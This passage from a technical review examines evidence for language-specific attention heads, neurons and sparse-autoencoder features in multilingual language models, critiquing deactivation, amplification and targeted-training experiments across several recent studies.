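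In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that determine the output language. They gave models five example translations without any instruction, so only the examples indicated the target language. They then made a corrupted prompt whose example translations were correct but in the wrong languages. While a model processed this prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average output on normal prompts, and measured how much more probable the correct next token became. This technique, *activation patching*, measures the effect of an actual intervention instead of estimating it with a linear approximation.

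In Google's Gemma-3 12B, only five to ten heads had a large effect. These "language heads" were mostly different from the heads that mattered when the examples were in the right language but had unrelated meanings. When Lasnier and colleagues set the highest-scoring language heads to zero (1% of all heads), the model could no longer translate reliably out of English and mixed several languages in one sentence. Translations into English got worse but stayed in English. Removing random heads didn't have these effects. They conclude that English is the model's default and that the language heads override it.

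However, largely the same heads mattered in all 20 translation directions, which covered ten languages besides English, so these heads are not specialised for one language. The vector they produced did change with the target language. When Lasnier and colleagues decoded the top head's average output into words, they got "French" and "Quebec" for translation into French, and "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili. Comparing lists of important heads would therefore miss that the same heads carry different information for each language.

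Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, also used patching to find heads for individual languages. They translated five tasks, such as naming a country's capital, into each language and shuffled the example answers. They then measured how well each head's normal output restored the correct answer. This identifies heads that help with the task when it is in Bengali, for example, but these heads may help just as much in Spanish. In fact, Banerjee and colleagues select a shared set of heads that rank highly in at least 75% of their languages. They did not deactivate heads to check which languages suffered, so their use of "language-specific" rests on the score alone. (They went on to edit the weights of these heads to reduce harmful answers, which tests something else.)

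### Deactivating heads one at a time

Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, masked individual heads in a compressed version of Aya-23-8B rather than scoring them. He tested heads in 12 of the model's 32 layers, all near the end, on 500 reading questions in English and the same 500 in Hindi. GPT-3.5 judged the answers. He sorted the heads by whether masking them affected only English, only Hindi, both languages or neither.

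Naufil classifies heads as specialised based only on the effect of deactivating them. This is normally the stronger kind of evidence, but he sets no minimum effect size, and his lists suggest that very small changes counted. Only 12 of the 384 heads are in the group that affected neither language. It is implausible that the other 97% of heads in these layers each make a real difference on their own, given that Liu and colleagues removed about 20 random heads from the same model at once and saw almost no change in perplexity.

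His examples also suggest that many of the effects are noise. On one question about uranium, masking any of eight heads changed the answer from "insoluble" to "soluble" compounds. On another, masking any of five heads corrected a mistake. The model probably gave the competing answers nearly equal probability on both questions, so many small disturbances could have changed the answer. Masking each head again on a second set of questions would show whether the English and Hindi groups are stable.

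By contrast, *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?* (2021) found that heads specific to one language pair were rare in a translation system and that most important heads were independent of language. That system translated several languages into a single one, so it never had to select an output language and did not need the kind of head that Lasnier and colleagues found.

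### Retrieval heads and retrieval-transition heads

A *retrieval head* copies information from earlier in the prompt. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) looked for these heads in five languages by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking the model about it. A head gets a point each time the model writes a word from the hidden sentence while the head gives most of its attention to that same word. The head's score is its points divided by the sentence's length, and a head with an average score of 0.01 or more counts as a retrieval head.

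In Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of retrieval heads passed this threshold in all five languages and 13% in only one. The figures were 46% and 12% in Llama-3.1 8B, and 42% and 26% in Phi-3.5, a smaller model from Microsoft. Patel and colleagues call the heads that passed in only one language "language-specific", but the label describes selectivity based on a score. The threshold is also a low, hard cutoff, so a head that scored 0.011 in English and 0.009 in the other languages would count as English-specific.

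They then put the hidden sentence in English and asked for the answer in another language, such as German. A head that attends to the English word while the model writes its German equivalent is a *retrieval-transition head*. Another language model matched the words between languages, but a person who checked its English-Chinese matches found only about two thirds correct, so the scores contain a fair amount of error. For each language, between zero and six of the top 15 retrieval-transition heads in Qwen were also among the top 15 retrieval heads.

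Patel and colleagues masked 25 heads at a time and tested the models with the question and answer in the same language. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1's average accuracy across four languages fell from 60.7% to 38.9% with retrieval heads masked and to 6.7% with retrieval-transition heads masked. Masking random heads lowered the average to 52.0%, but accuracy in Swahili fell from 48.0% to 27.2%, so results for weaker languages need particular caution. In Qwen, masking retrieval-transition heads produced incoherent text more often than masking retrieval heads.

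The scores and masking tests are evidence that retrieval-transition heads perform a particular function, but not that any are specific to one language. Their rankings are similar across languages, and masking the ones found for English reduced Llama's accuracy in English from 73.2% to 3.6%. Patel and colleagues masked each language's heads only while testing that language. To tell whether any heads are language-specific, they would also need to mask the German heads and test Chinese, for instance.

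The masking may also not fully deactivate a head. The paper's formula replaces all of a head's attention scores with the same large negative number, which is intended to bring its attention weights close to zero. But the softmax function, which turns scores into weights, depends only on the differences between scores, so identical scores produce equal weights. If the code follows the formula, a masked head adds an average of all positions to the residual stream instead of adding nothing. The random heads were masked the same way, so the comparison with them is still fair.

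### Where the studies place these heads

The studies find heads that matter for one language in quite different parts of the network. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) gives the layers for the patching method used in *Soteria*.

| Study | Evidence for specialisation | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Gradient score and deactivation across languages | Mostly lower layers |
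| Lasnier and colleagues | Patching score and deactivation | Top two heads in layers 17 and 24 of Gemma-3 4B |
| Banerjee | Patching score | 12–20 for languages with more training text, 28–31 for those with little (Llama-3.1 8B) |
| Naufil | Deactivation, one head at a time | Tested only near the end |
| Patel and colleagues, retrieval heads | Attention score and masking | Mainly the final layers |
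| Patel and colleagues, retrieval-transition heads | Attention score and masking | Mainly 14–23 of 28 (Qwen2.5-7B) |

Much of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. LAHIS uses the loss on every token of ordinary text, which favours heads that help the model read a language at all, such as early heads that might join word fragments together. Patching and attention scores focus on the point where the model produces an answer, so they favour heads that contribute late. This would fit the three-stage picture, with reading in the lower layers and the choice of output language further up.

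But the gradient approximation could produce the same pattern. If LAHIS gives too low a score to heads that make the model's output language certain, it would miss some of the higher-layer heads that patching finds. Computing both scores on the same model and then deactivating the heads on which they disagree would help separate the two explanations.

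## Switching language neurons off, turning them up and training only them

A model may not need a neuron that is active mainly on French. To find out, researchers deactivate each language's neurons in turn and test the model on every language. They have also raised the neurons' activations to push a model towards a language, and trained only these neurons in the hope of improving the model's performance in a language with little compute.

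### Reading a deactivation matrix

The results of a deactivation experiment fit into a matrix, with a row for each language's deactivated neurons and a column for each language tested. If each set of neurons is language-specific, the damage is greatest on the diagonal, where the neurons and the test belong to the same language. It is safest to compare scores within a column, because they come from the same test. An extra row for randomly chosen neurons indicates how much damage comes from deactivating neurons of any kind.

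Tang and colleagues made such a table for Llama-2 70B, using the neurons that LAPE had selected. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10:

| Neurons removed | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.42 |
| Chinese | **2.46** | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
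| Japanese | 3.21 | **1.84** | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | **2.50** | 2.29 | 3.01 | 3.59 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | **2.01** | 3.14 | 3.34 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 2.74 | 3.19 | 2.49 | **2.74** | 3.59 |
| Indonesian | 3.67 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 2.67 | 3.21 | **2.84** |

Each language scores lowest when its own neurons are removed (the diagonal). Removing the Chinese neurons lowers the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing a random set lowers it only to 4.18. Removing the random set changes no score by more than 0.26 and raises three of them, which gives a rough idea of the noise in the ratings.

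But these neurons are only partly language-specific, because removing one language's neurons also damages other languages. Removing the Spanish neurons lowers the French score to 2.57, almost as far as removing the French neurons does. Some of this drop is expected because LAPE can assign the same neuron to both languages. Vietnamese, however, is unrelated to French and Spanish, and removing its neurons still lowers each of their scores by a full point. Averaged over the table, a language's score falls by 1.4 points when its own neurons are removed and by 0.6 points when another language's are.

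The random row is also a weak control. LAPE's threshold keeps only very active neurons, while a random set consists mostly of less active ones, whose removal should do less harm anyway. A fairer comparison would use neurons that are equally active but not language-specific.

The language-specific effect is much clearer in perplexity than in free-form answers. In Llama-2 7B, removing a language's neurons mainly raised perplexity in that language, and Tang and colleagues found similar patterns in BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2. Free-form answers are probably a harsher test because each wrong word becomes part of the text the model continues from, so errors accumulate.

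In one of their examples, they deactivated the neurons for Simplified Chinese and asked the model to describe reaching the summit of Everest. It answered in Traditional characters, inserted an English sentence and spelled part of the mountain's name in Latin letters. But the answer was still about a climber who felt excited at the top, which suggests that the model needed these neurons to write consistently in Simplified Chinese but not to understand the question.

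### Larger effects, and none for school subjects

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, found far larger and cleaner effects. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which had been trained further to follow requests. They measured the average size of each neuron's value on English, Spanish and Chinese text and on Python code, rather than how often the neuron was active. A neuron's share for one of these four domains is its average in that domain divided by the sum of its four averages, so a neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each.

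For each domain, they deactivated the 2% of neurons with the highest shares, leaving out a few that are extremely active on all text. They then subtracted the effect of deactivating the same number of random neurons:

$$\Delta_{d' \to d} = \mathcal{L}_d(\text{neurons of } d' \text{ off}) - \mathcal{L}_d(\text{random neurons off})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the average loss per token on domain *d*. On the diagonal, the average damage was 1.82 nats in Qwen, 2.19 in Llama and 3.37 in Mistral, so perplexity was about 6, 9 and 29 times as high as with random neurons removed. Off the diagonal, the averages were within 0.06 nats of zero. The largest damage was 8.58 nats, on Chinese in Mistral, while the damage to English from the same deactivation was 0.013 nats.

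These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Tang and colleagues, whose sets for most languages in Llama-2 70B contained between 0.2% and 0.3% of all neurons. Armstrong and colleagues removed 2% for each domain. Set size doesn't fully explain the difference, since removing only 0.5% raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats in Mistral, though by only 0.57 in Qwen.

The choice of domains also makes a clean diagonal more likely. None of the four is as close to another as Spanish is to French, so the matrix cannot show the kind of overlap that Tang and colleagues found. The English text came from Wikipedia, while the Spanish and Chinese came from a collection of translated texts, so some of the selected neurons may respond to the kind of text as well as its language.

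Armstrong and colleagues found no dedicated neurons when they applied the same method to school subjects. They divided exam questions into quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 60% for one domain, compared with between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons in the language experiment. Yet a simple linear classifier identified the subject from the models' internal states with more than 85% accuracy.

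A model can therefore encode a distinction clearly without having neurons specific to it, so a model that lost all its language-selective neurons in training might still represent each language differently.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese and English text consist of different tokens, so training on one changes neurons that the other hardly uses, while biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary. This explanation is plausible, but they compared finished models and did not train any on data with more or less shared vocabulary.

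Part of the contrast between languages and subjects in the deactivation results may also come from the measure, because they used loss for languages and accuracy for subjects. Switching off a subject's neurons reduced accuracy on that subject by up to 2.4 times as much as on other subjects, which they treat as a null result. The ratio for languages in Tang and colleagues' table of rated answers is similar, at about 2.2. The counts of selective neurons don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence that languages and subjects differ.

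The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers of all three models, while the English and code neurons were spread fairly evenly. Tang and colleagues had found a peak in language-selective neurons in the early layers of Llama-2, a base model (one without instruction tuning). Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning removes the need for these neurons in the early layers, but the difference probably has more to do with the model family, because the base versions of Llama-3.1 and Mistral Nemo have no early peak either, and neither does BLOOM. Isolating the effect of tuning would require comparing base and tuned versions of the same model.

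### What a zeroed neuron leaves open

If deactivating a set of neurons damages a model's performance in a language, the model depends on their output for that language, at least with its current weights. But deactivation also puts the network into a state it never encountered in training, which may disrupt later layers and add to the damage caused by the missing information.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, question whether zero is a neuron's "off" state. In Llama-3.1 8B, they report an average activation of about −0.26, with a tenth of the values below about −0.68. The model's activation function never returns less than −0.28, so these must be its inputs. For an input of −0.26, it returns about −0.11. A typical inactive neuron therefore still contributes a little, and setting it to zero removes that contribution,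 even in languages on which the neuron is rarely active. This could cause some of the off-diagonal damage.

They also replaced the neurons' values with constants other than zero. On a test that asks for an exact phrase from a passage, Llama-3.1 got 56% of the Chinese answers exactly right. Setting the Chinese neurons to zero lowered this to 33%. Setting them to their own average on Chinese text lowered it to 10%, although that average is an ordinary value for each neuron. This may be partly because the model uses the neurons' variation from token to token, which a constant removes. If the neurons only signalled "this is Chinese", holding them at a typical Chinese value should have done little harm.

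Zeroing the neurons selected by LAPE lowered scores on the passage questions by 9 to 23 points for Llama and by 16 to 33 for Mistral Nemo. In Mondal and colleagues' other test, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Zeroing the same neurons lowered those scores by at most 1.5 points in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. Their conclusion that zeroing doesn't reduce task performance much therefore holds only for the sentence test. A plausible reason is that the sentence test only requires choosing one of three labels, while the passage test requires exact wording in the language. As in the Everest example, the neurons seem to matter more for producing a language than for understanding a text.

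A clean diagonal can't show that the neurons carry nothing else, because the matrix contains only the tests that someone chose to run. Armstrong and colleagues added one, a set of 150 maths problems written in English. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
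| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered scores by far the most, by 16 to 24 points more than removing random ones. These neurons are selective for Python, and deactivating them barely affects the prediction of ordinary English text, yet the models depend on them to solve problems in English. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered Llama's score by 10 points, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to Chinese mathematical text in its training data. With only 150 problems, a gap of 10 points is about two standard errors, so this is weaker evidence than the result for code.

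### Turning language neurons up

If a language's neurons help determine which language a model writes, raising their values should make it write that language. Llama-2 70B answered only 40% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian. When Tang and colleagues set the Indonesian neurons to their average value on Indonesian text, that share rose to 99%. For Vietnamese, it rose from 60% to 97%. The quality ratings changed little, from 4.16 to 4.28 in Indonesian and from 3.70 to 3.57 in Vietnamese.

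Gurgurov and colleagues developed a gentler version that they call language arithmetic. They add a neuron's average value for the target language, $b_i$, to its current value instead of replacing it:

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i$$

Adding a value to a neuron's activity raises it but preserves its variation from token to token. The researchers can also deactivate the neurons of an unwanted language by multiplying their activity by zero. In their main test, they asked Llama-3.1 8B six short questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages and tried to force answers in a different language. Adding and deactivating together succeeded in 55% of cases, compared with 43% when they replaced values instead of adding to them. It was easier to force answers in languages with more training text.

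Adding the target language's neurons also raised translation scores by up to 10%, and neurons from related languages often helped too. Results were more mixed on reading comprehension and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and neurons from distant languages sometimes lowered scores on these tasks.

Gurgurov and colleagues then deactivated the neurons of one major language after another while Llama-3.1 answered 70 English questions. Without its English neurons, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. When its French neurons were deactivated too, its non-English answers were mainly in Russian. After the neurons of more languages were deactivated, answers appeared in Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. The model seems to fall back on other languages in a ranked order when its first choice is suppressed.

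Some answers stayed in English throughout, which Gurgurov and colleagues interpret as a strong preference for English. But LAPE finds very few English neurons, so the experiment may have left most of what the model uses to write English untouched.

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, tested amplification in 18 languages and six models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs families. They replaced each neuron's value with the highest average it had reached on any sentence in the target language. By their own score, this steered the models successfully in about 92% of cases.

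That score is lenient. It compares the probabilities of the same answer in two languages and counts any shift towards the target language as a success, even if the answer in that language remains extremely unlikely. Setting the English neurons to zero, which should suppress English, also shifted the balance from Indonesian towards English in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Their more informative translation tests used two prompts, one that named the target language and one that only said to translate into "the target language". BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the vague prompt, amplifying the French neurons in SeaLLMs-v3 7B raised its BLEU score from 0.3 to 25.0. When the prompt named French, amplification lowered the score from 30.5 to 29.1. Across 16 languages and six models, amplification lowered the score in about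 two thirds of cases when the prompt named the language. The neurons apparently determine which language the model writes in, so amplifying them helps little when the prompt already specifies the language.

Results on reasoning and knowledge tests fit this interpretation. Amplifying a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points. Amplifying another language's neurons usually reduced accuracy, by as much as 7.2 points on a pronoun-resolution test.

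### Training only the language neurons

If a few thousand neurons are specific to a language, training only those might improve the model in that language without disturbing the rest of it. Two studies that tried this seem to contradict each other.

To improve cross-lingual transfer, Mondal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on 100,000 English examples of the sentence-relation task, then tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. They used LoRA in the MLP blocks and limited its changes to the English neurons, the target language's neurons or both. None of these choices improved transfer. Llama's accuracy in Vietnamese was 80.5% without neuron training and between 80.1% and 80.3% with it. Training ten random neurons per layer gave 80.1%.

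Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, report gains from training only the weights of neurons that LAPE had selected for a language, between 0.2% and 1% of the model. They trained the same two models and Aya Expanse 8B on up to 100 million tokens of text in each of 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. Llama-3.1's average score over six tests in these languages rose from 29.6 to 33.0. Results across models and languages ranged from a gain of 21.5 points for Maltese in Aya to a loss of 2.4 for Slovenian in Mistral Nemo.

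The choice of models can't explain the conflict, since both studies used Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. Gurgurov and colleagues point out that Mondal and colleagues studied languages with more training text and used LoRA instead of training the neurons' weights directly. Both could matter, but a more basic difference is what the neurons were trained on. Mondal and colleagues used English examples of a task and tested whether the learning transferred to languages such as Urdu, while Gurgurov and colleagues used text in the target language itself, such as 100 million tokens of Maltese. It would be surprising if training on that much Maltese didn't affect how well a model handles the language.

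English examples are also poorly suited to training Urdu neurons. A neuron that is rarely active on English contributes little to the model's predictions there, so training on English tends to change it little. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers at the same time, which may have been enough for the model to learn the task. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was a hundredth of the one in the later study, so the neurons may barely have changed. Their result is good evidence that this method doesn't work, but weak evidence about how much language neurons could help transfer.

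The later study has problems with its baselines. Training the whole model lowered the six-test average to 11.9 and reduced reading comprehension to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A full training run that damages a model so badly is not a serious competitor. The comparison with an equal number of random neurons is more useful. These are the averages for Llama-3.1:

| Test | Before training | Random neurons | Language neurons |
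|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into the language (FLORES) | 11.62 | 15.84 | 16.57 |
| Translation into English (FLORES) | 28.82 | 30.95 | 31.37 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.52 | 59.82 | 66.84 |
| Topic classification | 40.89 | 34.07 | 44.94 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 63.08 | 58.82 | 63.01 |

Most of the improvement in translation came from training on the language, whichever neurons were trained. On a second translation test, training random neurons gave slightly better translations into English than training the language neurons. Training the language neurons gave clearly better results in comprehension, classification and general ability, mainly because training random neurons made the model worse at these. The choice of neurons therefore mattered less for learning the language than for preserving the model's existing abilities.

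This advantage is useful in practice, but it may not come from language selectivity. The random neurons were spread evenly over the layers, while the language neurons were mostly in the upper ones. Changes near the output have fewer later layers to disrupt, so random neurons from the same upper layers might have done just as well. It is also unclear how little the selected neurons contributed to English before training, because Gurgurov and colleagues calculated LAPE over only the 12 target languages. A comparison with random neurons from the same layers would settle much of this.

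Training made the internal states for translations of the same sentence more similar. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.905 after training language neurons, 0.877 after training random neurons and 0.875 after training with LoRA. This suggests that training neurons selected for one language can bring its states closer to those of other languages. However, cosine similarity can also rise between sentences with unrelated meanings, so the increase alone doesn't show that the languages share more content.

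In the later layers, training changed the weights that determine a neuron's output vector three to five times as much as those that determine its activation. Training therefore mostly changed what the neurons write to the residual stream, and had much less effect on when they become active. LAPE could miss most of this change because it only measures how often a neuron is active.

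## What activation statistics leave undetermined

Suppose LAPE selects a neuron that is active on 70% of Thai tokens and 5% of tokens in every other language. These rates don't show whether the neuron helps the model recognise Thai and handle it accordingly. A neuron that detects the Thai alphabet would have the same rates, and so might one that responds to the kind of article Thai speakers write. Deactivating the neuron wouldn't separate these explanations, because a model that couldn't read the alphabet would also get worse at Thai.

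### Script and tokenisation

Hardly any other major language uses the Thai alphabet, so in most experiments the alphabet and the language always occur together. LAPE can also assign neurons to a language that the model never learned. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian, and most of the selected neurons were labelled Japanese. Hindi and Russian had a moderate number, while English, French, German and Turkish had few or none.

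The paper suggests that script is the likely cause, which fits the pattern. The four languages with few neurons all use the Latin alphabet, so a neuron that detects Latin letters is active on all of them, and its entropy is too high for LAPE to select it. A neuron that detects Japanese characters, or the unusual tokens a Persian vocabulary turns them into, is active only on Japanese, so LAPE can select it.

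Tokenisation might also explain some overlaps between languages. In SeaLLMs-v3 7B, Rahmanisa and colleagues found shared neurons for Indonesian and Malay, which are closely related, but also for Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which are not. Those three languages all use the Latin alphabet and have very little training text. Their shared neurons may respond to the short word fragments that tokenisers produce for such languages.

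Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, converted about 1,000 sentences in each of nine languages, including Hindi, Russian and Chinese, into Latin letters. They then ran LAPE on the original and romanised text in Llama and Gemma 2 models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The two resulting sets of neurons typically had a Jaccard similarity (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) below 0.3. Similarity between the romanised languages' neurons and the English ones was near zero, so the models weren't simply treating romanised Hindi as English. Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect, with similarities often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. The neurons LAPE selects therefore seem to depend far more on letters and words than on grammar.

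The native and romanised sets overlap more than Verma and colleagues suggest when they call them almost disjoint. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.3 share 46% of their neurons. The procedure also exaggerates the difference, because they romanised all the languages together and then selected neurons again. For example, a neuron that is active on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script may also become active on Russian once both languages are in Latin letters. Its entropy then rises and it drops out of the Hindi set, even though its activation rate on Hindi hasn't changed. Comparing each neuron's activation rates on native and romanised Hindi would avoid this problem.

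Verma and colleagues also replaced the activations of neurons selected only for native-script Hindi with those neurons' average activations on English. This multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 7.7 in Llama-3-8B, but cut it to 0.31 of its original value in Llama-3.2-1B. They attribute the drop to the smaller model switching to English. That would explain lower perplexity on text the model writes itself, but not on fixed Hindi sentences, so the result is hard to interpret.

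Serbian offers a cleaner test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and can convert one to the other without loss. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) tested five Gemma 3 models on 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. It compared the features of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rather than neurons. An SAE is a second network that learns to break a model's internal state into a few active features out of many thousands. The same sentence in the two alphabets had a Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different alphabets. Paraphrases within one alphabet averaged 0.54, so changing the script altered the features slightly less than changing the wording. From the smallest model to the largest, the similarity of the same sentence across scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while that of unrelated sentences fell from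 0.42 to 0.21.

These results can both be right. Karne counted every active feature, and many of those presumably encode content. Verma and colleagues counted only units that LAPE had picked for responding to few languages. A model could encode a sentence's meaning in much the same way in both alphabets and still have separate units for reading each one. Serbian is also an easy case, since models see plenty of it in both scripts, whereas machine-romanised Chinese is rare. (Karne's set of sentences is small, and the experiment didn't test whether the model uses the shared features.)

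### Corpus and task

Thai Wikipedia isn't a translation of French Wikipedia, so the two differ in topic and style as well as language. LAPE's high activation threshold excludes neurons that respond to narrow topics, but not those that respond to a general kind of text.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate language from culture. They calculated LAPE on Wikipedia in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian, then on texts from the six corresponding cultures, such as proverbs, social norms and survey statements about values. Each time they selected the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons. Across four models, an average of 56.7% of the culture neurons were not among those selected for the associated language. Namazifard and Galke call these "pure" culture neurons and conclude that models encode culture and language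 in largely separate populations of neurons.

A "pure" German culture neuron could also be a German-language neuron that responds to proverbs and survey statements but not to encyclopaedia articles. If most of a culture's texts are in its own language, the culture score is just LAPE with a different corpus, and one of Namazifard and Galke's examples is a survey answer rewritten as a German sentence. In Llama-3.1 8B, deactivating the pure culture neurons had about 76% of the effect of deactivating all culture neurons, but they measured perplexity only on the cultural texts, so this result fits either explanation. A better test would use German texts about Persian customs and Persian texts about German ones. Under either explanation, fewer than half of the neurons selected on one corpus were also in the matching set from the other, so any list of "German neurons" that comes from Wikipedia alone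 needs caution.

The number of languages in which a neuron is active also depends on the task. *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) showed this in older models, mainly BLOOMZ-7B, by giving the model the same question in ten languages and recording whether each neuron was active at the last token in all ten, in several, in exactly one or in none. Far more neurons were active in all ten languages when the model judged whether one sentence follows from another than when it named capital cities. Neurons active in one language or several were more common in the capital-city task.

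Within each task, almost no neuron stayed in the same class on every question. This result overstates how unstable the neurons are, because a single exception among hundreds of questions disqualifies a neuron, and each classification rests on one token per language. LAPE averages over millions of tokens and should be much more stable. Still, "French neuron" describes an average over a corpus, and the neuron may behave differently on any particular French question. Comparing two checkpoints of a model would require using the same texts and the same task for both.

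### How much an active neuron contributes

LAPE uses only the sign of a neuron's gate and ignores the gate's size, the second factor and the length of the output vector. Suppose neurons A and B both have output vectors of length 1. On a French token, A has a gate of 0.1 and a second factor of 0.2, so it adds a vector of length 0.02 to the residual stream. B has a gate of −0.2 and a second factor of 5, so it adds a vector of length 1. LAPE counts A as active and B as inactive, although the vector B adds is 50 times as long.

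LAPE can therefore miss changes in what a neuron writes to the residual stream, as when Gurgurov and colleagues trained language neurons. Conversely, a neuron's LAPE score can change a lot while its contribution hardly changes, for example if its gate values on English text move from just below zero to just above it.

Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by measuring a neuron's contribution much as PLND does, from the size of its value and the length of its output vector, but as a share of the block's total. Their model, BLOOMZ, has no gates. In a gated model, the neuron's value would have to be the product of the gate's output and the number it multiplies. The score still ignores direction, so two neurons with large outputs that cancel each other out would both rate as important.

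They also deactivated the neurons that were inactive at the last token in all ten languages, about 77% of the total. Accuracy on the sentence task in English fell from 53.8% to 36.6%, roughly the same as after deactivating a random 75% of neurons (36.0%). Most of the deactivated neurons were probably active earlier in the text, since on the capital-city task fewer than 0.8% of neurons stayed inactive on every token of a prompt. The drop in accuracy therefore does not prove that inactive neurons contribute a great deal.

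### Information spread over many neurons

As the experiment on school subjects showed, a model can encode a distinction without having neurons specific to it. The same could be true of languages. If 1,000 neurons were each active on 55% of French tokens and 45% of English ones, each would have an entropy of 0.688 nats, against a maximum of 0.693 for two languages, so none would count as selective under LAPE. A guess based on one neuron would be right 55% of the time. But a French token would activate about 550 of the neurons and an English token about 450. If the neurons varied independently, checking whether the count was above 500 would identify the language of a single token more than 99.9% of the time. Real neurons aren't independent, so more of them would be needed, but a model has hundreds of thousands.

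The opposite problem is *superposition*, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that involves many neurons. A neuron then takes part in representing several unrelated properties, so its activation rate mixes them. SAEs are meant to recover the separate directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) applied LAPE to SAE features and found that counting the selected features in a text was enough to identify its language.

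In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) scored features in Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1 by their average activation in one language minus their average in nine others. For most languages, one feature per layer stood out. When they removed a language's top two features from the residual stream, loss rose much more in that language than in the others.

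Some of these features respond to the surrounding text as well as to letters or individual words. Deng and colleagues took sentences in one language and replaced the last noun with its equivalent in another. After a Spanish beginning, a French noun activated the Spanish features more, and the French features less, than the same noun did alone. The effect was weaker for Korean nouns, which could be due to their script or to Korean's greater distance from Spanish.

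In some layers, removing both top French features raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese, the combined effect was about the sum of the separate effects. This suggests the two French features are partly redundant, as heads and neurons can be.

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged internal states over each sentence instead of examining individual units. They tested one small model, the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. Using 400,000 European Parliament sentences with versions in Portuguese, Spanish and French, they calculated each language's average state, or centroid. In every layer, at least 96.5% of sentences were closest to their own language's centroid, even though the three versions had the same content.

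They then trained a simple classifier to recognise about 200 languages from these sentence averages. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of a language's sentences it finds with the share of its guesses that are right, was 0.91 in the first layer and between 0.88 and 0.91 in the others. Script clearly helped the classifier. Thai, the only language in the data written in its script, scored 0.99 or 1.00 in every layer, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored between 0.74 and 0.77.

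To see how the model treats text without a clear language, Martins and Dunn collected 70 sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). They conclude that the model leans towards Spanish. Their full results are messier:

| Layers | Closest centroid for most ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|
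| 1–3 | Portuguese |
| 4–7 | Spanish |
| 8 | Portuguese |
| 9–14 | Spanish |
| 15–16 | French |

In layers 14 to 16, at least 97% of the sentences were closest to the French centroid even when a clearly Portuguese sentence came first, although none of them could be French. The centroids come from parliamentary speeches and evidently don't reliably identify the language of short news sentences in those layers, so the lean towards Spanish is weak evidence about how the model resolves ambiguity.

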